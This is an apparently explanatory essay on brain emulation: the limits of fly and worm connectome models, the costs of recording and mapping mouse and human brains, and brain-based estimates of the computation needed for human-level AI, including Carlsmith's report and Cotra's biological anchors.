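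Uploading may well come in degrees, but we need a scale to measure them. As the essay points out, under Andregg's usage the 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body, and so is any model that uses data on real connections. We can at least use the conditions in the 2025 report to identify what is missing. That report also discloses that Shiu owns shares in Eon.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

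About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx* (2026). They had connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly, and the fly walked.

The fly's body sent 148 signals about the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers mixed these at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including some that detect smells in a worm. They kept the worm's wiring fixed. They put an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by deep reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bringing the leg movements closer to those of real flies. After training, the legs followed those movements closely and in the right order.

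Worms have no legs, so this resemblance cannot mean that the model works like a fly. The trained network had learned to turn whatever rhythms came out of the worm's wiring into steps. Brunton and her colleagues suggested that a random network could work just as well as the worm's, but they didn't test this, and a reviewer for the journal eLife said they should have. Reviewers also objected that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their wiring may be good at producing rhythms, which the trained network may have used. Walking is also unusually easy to get from a network that can oscillate, so a worm's wiring might do much worse at a task like steering by sight.

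The experiment applies less clearly to Eon's fly than the headlines suggested. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its model's parts. But Eon says in its own post that it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used walking controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, who studies such models at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly.

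Turaga is probably right about walking, because the controllers do most of it, but he may be wrong about feeding. In Eon's fly, the signal from sugar to MN9 has to cross the brain model, and in the 2024 tests it almost never got through when the model's wiring was shuffled. So the wiring probably contributed to the feeding in the video, but its role was much simpler than the video suggested, and the 2024 paper had already shown it without a body.

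### Beat Saber, Doom and the male fly

The missing nerve cord was becoming easier to add. Researchers at Janelia, with help from Google, had mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, and first reported the map in October 2025. Modelers could now, in principle, trace a command from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles.

By mid-September 2026, Mineault had seen hobbyists' videos of the fly's connectome playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, working in Minecraft, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. He concluded that most of the projects whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration made little use of what the fly saw, and its creator said that it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other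 projects, which trained a flexible network on top of it, as Brunton had, or adjusted its own weights until the task worked.

The second method is sometimes justified. The visual model that Eon borrowed also has trained parameters, and its makers showed that it predicts recordings from real neurons that they had not used to train it. A fly model that plays Doom can't be checked this way, because nobody has recordings of a real fly playing the game.

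### How to tell a copy from a puppet

A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how Brunton's group would have known that their model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. If they had used a fly's wiring and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, so they would have needed other tests to tell whether the model was meaningful.

The simplest test is to scramble the wiring and retrain the whole model for just as long. If the scrambled versions behave as well as the original, the behavior is no evidence that the particular wiring matters. Modelers were doing this well before the dispute over Eon. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) compares a network of 20,089 fly neurons with a shuffled version. But a badly scrambled network may fall silent or show seizure-like activity, and outperforming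 it shows only that brains need some balance between excitation and inhibition. A more demanding comparison would keep each neuron's type and its number of inputs and outputs, and change only its partners.

A second control replaces the brain model with something trivial, such as the three rules for dust, sugar and walking. If the rules succeed where a shuffled brain fails, as would probably happen with Eon's fly, then the wiring carries the signal, but the task is too easy to show whether it does so the way a real fly's wiring does.

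Researchers can also test a model by comparing its internal activity with that of a real brain. The critical essay raised the question of whether Eon's model had the moving bump of activity that real flies use as a compass. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model of that circuit had reproduced it. A faithful copy should produce the bump without being designed to, and the activity of its other neurons should match recordings too. Such recordings are still scarce. Schons reports that the most complete ones at single-cell resolution cover about 80 percent of the neurons in a zebrafish larva and half of those in the worm, but only about 1 percent of those in the fruit fly.

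Interventions test a model more convincingly than recordings do, because a model can match normal activity for the wrong reasons. If silencing a neuron has the same unexpected effect in the model and in the animal, the match is unlikely to be chance, especially when the modelers publish the prediction first. The Ir94e test comes close to this. To test a model of a whole fly this way, researchers would have to repeat the exercise across many behaviors, in hungry and well-fed flies, and in situations not used to build the model.

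All these tests concern flies in general. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a copy of one individual, whose activity must resemble the original's more than any other brain's. Researchers could test this by training some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a second, mapping all the brains, and having a colleague who did not know which was which run the copies. If each copy avoided the smell its original was trained to avoid, the map would have captured a memory. If the copies all behaved alike, either the memory lies in something the microscope doesn't show, or the modelers don't yet know how to read it.

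## What copying a mouse or human brain would take

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. To emulate either brain, scientists would have to record its neurons' activity, map its connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. The table gives the main figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second. "Tera" means a trillion, and peta, exa and zetta are each a thousand times the one before.

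| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 420–460 mm³ | 1–1.5 million mm³ |
| Most single neurons recorded at once | 1 million (1–2%) | About 1,000 (effectively 0%) |
| Largest piece mapped down to synapses | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | 1 mm³ (under 0.0001%) |
| Image data for a complete map | 0.5–1 exabyte | 1–2.8 zettabytes |
| Memory to run a simple model | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
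| Speed to run it in real time | 5–10 petaFLOP/s | 10 exaFLOP/s |

The last two rows are the closest to being met, and the recording row is the furthest away.

### Recording the neurons

Modelers need recordings to set the properties that a wiring diagram leaves out, and to test the finished model. The largest recordings in mice use calcium imaging, in which genetically altered neurons glow when they are active. In 2024 one group followed about a million neurons in the mouse cortex this way, but took only two readings a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes. Schons takes 200 readings a second as the target. For a whole mouse brain that means

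70 million neurons × 200 = 14 billion readings per second,

or 7,000 times what the 2024 group achieved. Faster methods exist, but they cover far fewer neurons. Voltage imaging can follow individual spikes at 400 readings a second, but in the mouse cortex it has so far covered only a few hundred neurons at once.

Better microscopes alone will not close this gap, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues put the limit for seeing single cells at 1 to 1.5 millimeters below the surface, and much of a mouse's brain lies deeper. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage tissue as they enter. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain may not happen until late this century, if ever. In people, doctors can't add genes throughout the brain to make neurons glow, so researchers rely on implanted electrodes.

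Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to predict the activity of neurons from their structure. Researchers would record and then map the same small pieces of tissue, train a program to find the relationship, and apply it to brains that they had only mapped. An encouraging result from 2021 is that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex, which a microscope can measure, predicts its strength. But strength is only one of the properties a model needs. Schons calls the general idea speculative. He can't say whether a working prototype would need 100 or 10,000 units of data, where one unit is a cubic millimeter of tissue recorded for an hour. The only large sample of mammalian brain that has been both recorded and mapped, the MICrONS consortium's cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, cost about $100 million.

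### The cost of a map

Mapping is easier than recording in one respect, because the tissue is dead and researchers can take as long as they like. The difficulty is the amount of detail. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), the points in the image can be no more than a few tens of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) across to follow the finest fibers. At 10 nanometers, a cubic millimeter contains 100,000³, or a million billion, points. At two bytes per point, an image of a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimeters takes up an exabyte.

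Computers trace each fiber from one thin slice of tissue to the next, and they sometimes lose it or join it to a neighbor. If the chance of a mistake at each slice is p, the chance of following a fiber correctly through n slices is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance of an error at each slice, is 0.001 percent and the slices are 30 nanometers thick. A fiber one millimeter long crosses about 33,000 slices, and the computer traces it correctly 72 percent of the time. A fiber one centimeter long crosses ten times as many, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. A tracing program good enough for a fly can therefore fail in a mouse, whose neurons are much longer.

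People have to find and correct these mistakes, which is why a mouse map looked so expensive in 2023, when Wellcome, a British research charity, published a plan for one. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) reports that Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

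In today's dollars, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Rodent neurons are larger and more complex, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each one. The last column shows how low the cost per neuron would have to be to map a mouse brain for $100 million.

| | Neurons | At $100 each | At $1,000 each | At $1.43 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
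| Fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140 million | $200,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 billion | $100 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 trillion | $123 billion |

Scaling by the number of neurons is crude because neurons differ so much in size. A mouse's brain has about 22 times as much volume per neuron as a fly's. Scaling the fly's 33 person-years of proofreading by the number of neurons gives 16,500 person-years for a mouse, but scaling by volume gives about 370,000. Wellcome's estimate falls between the two. The price of $1,000 per neuron is probably too high as an average for the whole mouse brain, since about three-quarters of its neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are very small.

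If the cost of mapping a brain is proportional to its volume, a human map would cost about $270 billion even if a mouse map cost only $100 million. That is more than twice the figure in the table.

### Three ways to make it cheaper

In his 2026 essay, Schons claims that three recent techniques could produce a map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Researchers have tried all three on real tissue, but only on small pieces.

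Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges the tissue itself. Researchers soak it in a polymer like the absorbent material in diapers, then add water so that it swells evenly in all directions. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometers. If the tissue swells 16-fold, details 20 nanometers apart end up 320 nanometers apart, far enough for the microscope to separate them. Researchers can also stain particular proteins to help identify types of synapse, whereas an electron microscope gives them almost no information about which proteins are present.

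In 2025 a group using a form of expansion microscopy called LICONN traced the neurons in about a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. Imaging took six and a half hours. At that speed a single microscope would need more than 330 years to image a whole mouse brain. Finishing in five years would take nearly 70 microscopes, which is feasible because light microscopes are fairly cheap. A human brain presents other problems, including its size. Schons calculates that, expanded 24-fold in each dimension, it would take up 18 cubic meters and weigh about 19 metric tons.

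Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 harmless proteins into a mouse's neurons. Each neuron makes a random combination of the proteins, which serves as its barcode. After the animal dies, researchers stain for the proteins in turn, revealing the same barcode in every part of a neuron. If tracing software loses a fiber, it can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single-color stain. The barcodes also allowed fragments tenths of a millimeter apart to be matched.

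If the microscope records only whether each protein is present, 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, codes. On average, about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each code. The codes can still work because a neuron only needs to differ from others nearby, as with the fly's random Dscam1 proteins. But the neurons must make the proteins while the animal is alive, so the method is of little use for a human brain.

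The third technique is better tracing software. Google Research trained a program called PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, the program scores how closely the combined shape resembles a real neuron, and it rejects joins that score too low. Schons calculates that PATHFINDER speeds up proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour (a cubic millimeter is a billion cubic microns).

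Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million. But at 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 6.7 million hours, or roughly $330 million at the $50 an hour that Schons uses elsewhere. PATHFINDER alone therefore does not reduce the total to $100 million. The software would have to improve further, or barcodes would have to replace most of the checking.

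Schons's other figures are also higher. Later in the same essay, he puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. His guide estimates $200 million to $300 million for the first map and $50 million to $75 million for each later one, which would reuse the equipment. So $100 million is a plausible average for a project that makes several maps, but an optimistic price for the first. Even so, the estimated cost has fallen more than twentyfold from Wellcome's lowest figure three years earlier, mostly because of one technical advance in the most expensive step.

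Nobody has yet tested any of this at the necessary scale. The barcode experiment covered about 1/45,000 of a mouse brain. The largest mapping projects under way, which the US National Institutes of Health began funding in 2023, aim to map 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. One of them, led by the Allen Institute, has two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that mapping a whole mouse brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

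### Running the model

Computer hardware is the smallest obstacle. Schons estimates that about 20 of the latest GPUs, the chips that also run large AI models, could simulate a mouse brain made of the simplest model neurons, and about 20,000 could simulate a human one. Large AI companies already own more than that. The chips can do the arithmetic quickly enough, but each has less than 0.3 terabytes of memory, so the model must be split across many chips that constantly exchange signals and spend much of their time waiting for one another.

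The speeds in the table are uncertain. They imply about 100 million operations per second for each neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues also give a range of 0.3 million to 4 million, which would lower the speed needed for a mouse brain to at most 0.3 petaFLOP/s. Simulating neurons in more detail would raise it. These figures apply only to copying the brain's parts, and matching what a brain can do may take a very different amount of computation.

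The largest simulation so far has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his colleagues ran it in 2024 on 14,012 GPUs. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, about 120 times as long as a real brain would need.

Feng's group based the wiring on an MRI scan of his own brain. MRI shows the main bundles of fibers, but the smallest volume it can distinguish, about a cubic millimeter, contains tens of thousands of neurons, so the group had to guess how individual neurons connect. It also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, when the real number is probably several thousand. To test the model, the group converted the simulated spikes into the blood-oxygen signal that a functional MRI scanner would detect, and compared this with scans of Feng. The match was moderate, and the test is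 weak because many different patterns of spikes would produce the same average signal in each cubic millimeter.

Feng's model shows that a computer can handle 86 billion simple units at once. But the model lacks the map of synapses that Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation, and nothing suggests that it could hold a conversation or recognize a face.

Smaller models include much more biological detail. The Allen Institute has a model of about 230,000 neurons in a column of the mouse's visual cortex. Of these, 52,000 have realistic shapes, and simpler neurons surround them. The modelers adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from live mice. The model led to several predictions about how the cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of them. But matching the firing rates had not been enough to get the wiring right. A later study found that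 the model's pattern of electrical currents disagreed with recordings, and the modelers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

### Markram's ten years

The deadline for an earlier forecast of human brain emulation has already passed. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain in detail. At the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said building a human brain was possible within ten years.

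Many neuroscientists doubted it, but in 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project spent about €600 million, and the Swiss government paid for Blue Brain separately. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project in an open letter criticizing its narrow aims and its management. A mediator largely agreed with them. Markram lost control of the project the next year, and its focus shifted from simulating a whole human brain to building tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023, having produced detailed atlases of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons plan operations for epilepsy.

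Blue Brain kept closer to the original plan. Its largest published model, from 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. That is about 2 percent of the neurons in a rat's brain, and fewer than one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The model includes 60 types of cell with realistic branches and ion channels. Its spontaneous activity resembles that of living tissue, and it reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers silenced chosen neurons.

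The main criticism of Blue Brain concerns its wiring. Nobody had a map of a rat's cortex, so the modelers placed neurons according to measured densities, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and then removed enough connections to match the density of real synapses. The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes the wiring only statistically realistic. Later evidence from MICrONS supports him, because it found extra connections between neurons with similar responses, which a rule based on closeness would miss. Zanichelli and colleagues add that quite different settings can produce similar activity, a problem Marder also found in crabs.

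Markram's 2009 forecast was poor because he expected growing computer power to deliver a brain, when the measurements he needed did not exist and no one knew how long they would take to collect. Myers made much the same complaint about Kurzweil a year later. Markram could reply that he had no alternative, since the worm's was the only complete wiring diagram in 2009, but that lack of data is why the forecast was poor.

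Schons's forecasts have a better foundation, because he can point to finished maps of fly brains and a falling cost per neuron. They still depend on working out what neurons do from how they look, which nobody has shown to be possible in a mammal.

### When experts expect it

Schons thinks researchers could build a faithful emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, with about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and also gives more conservative ones. An Allen Institute article also gives three to eight years for the fish and the fly, and "a few decades" for a human, but it isn't an independent estimate because it reports on the work that Schons led.

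Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in memory. The median respondent expected much later dates.

| | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | Fly or fish: around 2030 | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | None given | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
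| Median neuroscientist surveyed | Worm: about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |

The neuroscientists surveyed expect an emulated worm more than a decade later than Schons expects an emulated fly. Part of the reason may be that Schons assumes generous funding, which the field has never had. He also spends his time with people who work on emulation, who tend to be hopeful about it. Most of the neuroscientists do not work on emulation and may not have followed the fall in mapping costs. But they know the biology well, and they have good reason for caution, since the worm's wiring diagram is 40 years old and the worm has still not been emulated.

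About 70 percent of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that long-term memories are mainly stored in the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Respondents did not agree on which features matter or how finely one would have to measure them to make a copy. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that someone could, in principle, build a working emulation from a preserved brain, which means the typical respondent thought failure was more likely than success, even with unlimited time.

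A 2026 review led by the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argues that the number of neurons is the wrong measure of progress. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Zhang's group ranks models by how detailed the measurements behind them are, how much of the brain those measurements cover, and whether researchers can keep updating them as the brain changes. Feng is one of the group, and his own model has the right number of neurons but would rank low because so little of its wiring comes from measurement.

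Zhang's group wants to build a "digital twin," a model of one living person's brain. Since nobody can map a living brain's synapses, the group proposes to combine electron microscope maps of small samples, average figures for cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the person. The twin might well help a doctor predict how a patient will respond to treatment. But if memories are stored in synapses, as most neuroscientists think, it would not contain the person's memories, because MRI can't detect individual synapses and the other two sources describe other people's brains.

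Schons does not expect the first human emulation to copy a particular person either. Its makers would have to pool data from many brains to get enough, so the result would be a generic human brain. It might think and learn as people do, which would be enough for human-level AI, but it would have to acquire its knowledge after being switched on.

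## Estimating the computing power of human-level AI from the brain

The brain can also inform forecasts of human-level AI even if no one copies it or learns how it works. It is the only thing known to do all the intellectual work people do, so the amount of computation it performs may indicate how much an AI would need. Forecasters can then estimate when computers will be able to perform that much computation.

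An estimate from the brain can suggest how much computation is enough for human abilities, but not the minimum needed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares making such an estimate to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is steel. If you can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, you know that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

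### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that he first counted the brain's switching operations, compared them with those in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers' computers at the time could do about a million per second. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

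Moravec later found a better method, which he published in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina sends signals to the brain through about a million fibers, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. Matching it therefore takes

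1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a human. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one-third or one-thousandth might have sounded just as plausible. Scaling up from the retina by size is also doubtful, because a cubic centimeter of cortex may do much more or less computing than a cubic centimeter of retina.

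In 1998 Moravec expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. By 2009, as Grace (2015) reports, he thought reaching that speed would take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because prices were falling more slowly. His earlier date was more accurate, since a chip that could do about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second cost around $10,000 in 2020, according to Carlsmith.

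Kurzweil made several estimates, starting from different parts of the brain.

| Year | Starting point | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | All connections between neurons | 10¹⁴ connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2005 | Regions that locate sounds | 10¹¹ for a thousandth of the brain × 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| 2005 | A simulated piece of cerebellum | 10⁴ per neuron × 10¹¹ neurons | 10¹⁵ |
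| 2012 | Pattern recognizers in the neocortex | 3,000 per cycle × 100 cycles per second × 300 million | 9 × 10¹³ |

The figure for sound came from the engineer Lloyd Watts, who had built software that did the work of those regions. In 2005 Kurzweil also gave an upper limit of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular person, allowing 1,000 calculations each time a signal crosses a synapse.

These figures agree with Moravec's to within a factor of a few hundred, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate based on sound processing, like Moravec's, assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as a sensory region that engineers can already imitate. The 2012 figure depends on Kurzweil's disputed theory of repeated modules.

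### Four methods and a range of ten thousand

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do what it does.
- The functional method starts with a region that engineers can already imitate and scales up, as Moravec did.
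- The limit method uses physics to find the most computation the brain's energy supply would allow.
- The communication method compares how fast signals travel around a brain and around a computer.

He relied most on the first. Its main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to represent the effect:

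10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The firing rate is much lower than the rates earlier authors used. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations a second for each connection therefore allows for far more activity than a brain has the energy to sustain.

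One FLOP is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 because the effect of a spike changes over a few thousandths of a second, and because synapses change as the brain learns. Training an artificial network by standard methods takes only a few times as much computation as running it, so he thinks 100 would probably cover learning too. But if a computer had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrived, even one FLOP per update would come to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

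The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on the model.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated 100 times a second | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, without the neuron's branches | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |

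Carlsmith thought the third model was probably more detailed than necessary. He also doubted that hormones, glia and other slower signals would add much to the total. They may be essential to how a brain works, but a computer needs fewer operations to simulate something that changes slowly or affects many cells at once.

The other methods set looser bounds. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy a computer must lose each time it erases a bit. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this also limits the number of operations a second. The communication method gives between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not examine that method closely.

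He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 percent. He acknowledged that these numbers have little support. His training is in philosophy, neuroscientists have no agreed answer, and the experts who talked to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

Counting parts can also give much too high an estimate. Carlsmith applied the same method to a computer chip with 20 billion transistors, each of which can switch about a billion times a second. At one FLOP per switch, the chip would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but it actually performs about 10¹⁴. Someone who didn't know how the chip groups its transistors would overestimate its power by a factor of 200,000. If the brain uses large groups of neurons to represent single quantities, as some recordings suggest, estimates based on counting synapses could be too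 high for the same reason.

### One neuron, many layers

The best evidence for a higher figure comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), they tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, and trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers of artificial units to do this accurately.

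Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make signals arriving together on the same branch reinforce one another. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith, working from a 2020 preprint, estimated what a seven-layer version would cost to run. It performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each thousandth of a second, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For the whole brain,

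2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s,

which is two million times his best guess.

This multiplication treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have very few inputs. Leaving them out reduces the total to about 4 × 10²⁰. The researchers also thought someone might find a smaller network that performs as well, so even the figure for one cell is an upper limit.

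More importantly, a system that takes a lot of computing to predict isn't necessarily doing a lot of useful computing itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If a neuron could learn this, the higher estimate would be much more believable. Without such a result, the study shows that Carlsmith's simple models leave out a lot of what a neuron does, but not that intelligence depends on what they leave out.

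### Running a mind and training one

By Carlsmith's best guess, at least one computer already had more computing power than the brain when he wrote. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times his estimate for the brain, but nobody had the software to make it intelligent.

Today's AI developers get most of that software by training. For a language model with N parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), a common approximation is

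running: 2N FLOP per token, and training: 6ND FLOP in total.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Producing a token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so at 50 tokens a second the model uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, well below Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have taken Fugaku about three years at full speed.

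Forecasters can therefore use an estimate of the brain's processing rate only to work out how fast a computer must be to run a finished AI. To estimate the computation needed to create one, they need a biological equivalent of training, and it isn't obvious what that is. A child learns for many years, but starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

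In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that tried several equivalents. She wanted to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level AI because AI might transform the economy while remaining worse than people at some kinds of work.

She called her equivalents biological anchors. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, lists six: one based on a human lifetime, three on neural networks, one on the genome and one on evolution. For the neural network and genome anchors, the training computation is roughly

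C = F × H × D, with D ≈ 1,700 × P⁰·⁸.

F is the computation needed to run the model for one second, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of examples needed to train them, estimated from experience with existing networks. H is the "effective horizon length," the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one that learns to run a company.

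The table gives the products of Cotra's central values, rounded to the nearest power of ten. She put wide ranges around those values.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters; H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ to 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same; H up to about 12 days | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ |
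| Neural network, long horizon | The same; H up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters; H as in the long horizon | 10³² to 10³⁵ |
| Evolution | 10²⁵ FLOP/s in all animals for about a billion years | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor assumes an AI could learn as efficiently as a child and start with a design as good as the one evolution produced. Cotra thought this optimistic, so she raised its estimate of the computing power needed and gave the anchor little weight.

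At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that developers must repeat the whole search. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a 2023 review, it counts the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. Most of that took place in tiny worms, because there are so many of them. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' world, which could be enormous. On the other hand, engineers can aim for intelligence directly, while evolution produced it only because it helped animals leave more offspring.

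Cotra gave 65 percent of the weight to the three neural network anchors, 25 percent to the other three, and 10 percent to the possibility that all six were too low. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052, and almost 80 percent by 2100.

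### The genome as a number of parameters

The genome anchor is closest to Kurzweil's argument. It assumes that a transformative AI would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but would need as much computation to run as a brain. Training would take the place of evolution, with each candidate scored on how well it did over a long period, just as a genome's success depends on the life of the animal that carries it.

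Myers objected to Kurzweil that the genome does not describe a brain part by part. This barely weakens the anchor, which doesn't depend on such a description. The anchor's parameters could be rules for growing a network, like the small "genomes" of Shuvaev and colleagues. They would even have to be something like a recipe, since 750 million parameters are too few to list a brain's connections.

The choice of which bytes to count also matters little. If only the 8.2 percent of the genome that natural selection preserves were relevant, P would be 12 times smaller, but D would fall only about sevenfold. The gaps between the other anchors are millions of times larger than this change.

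The recipe view is a bigger problem for the formula, because Cotra's rule for the number of examples comes from ordinary networks, where each parameter is the strength of one connection. In a recipe, changing one number can alter the whole brain, and whether the change is good may depend on many other numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks took far more training to find than ordinary ones.

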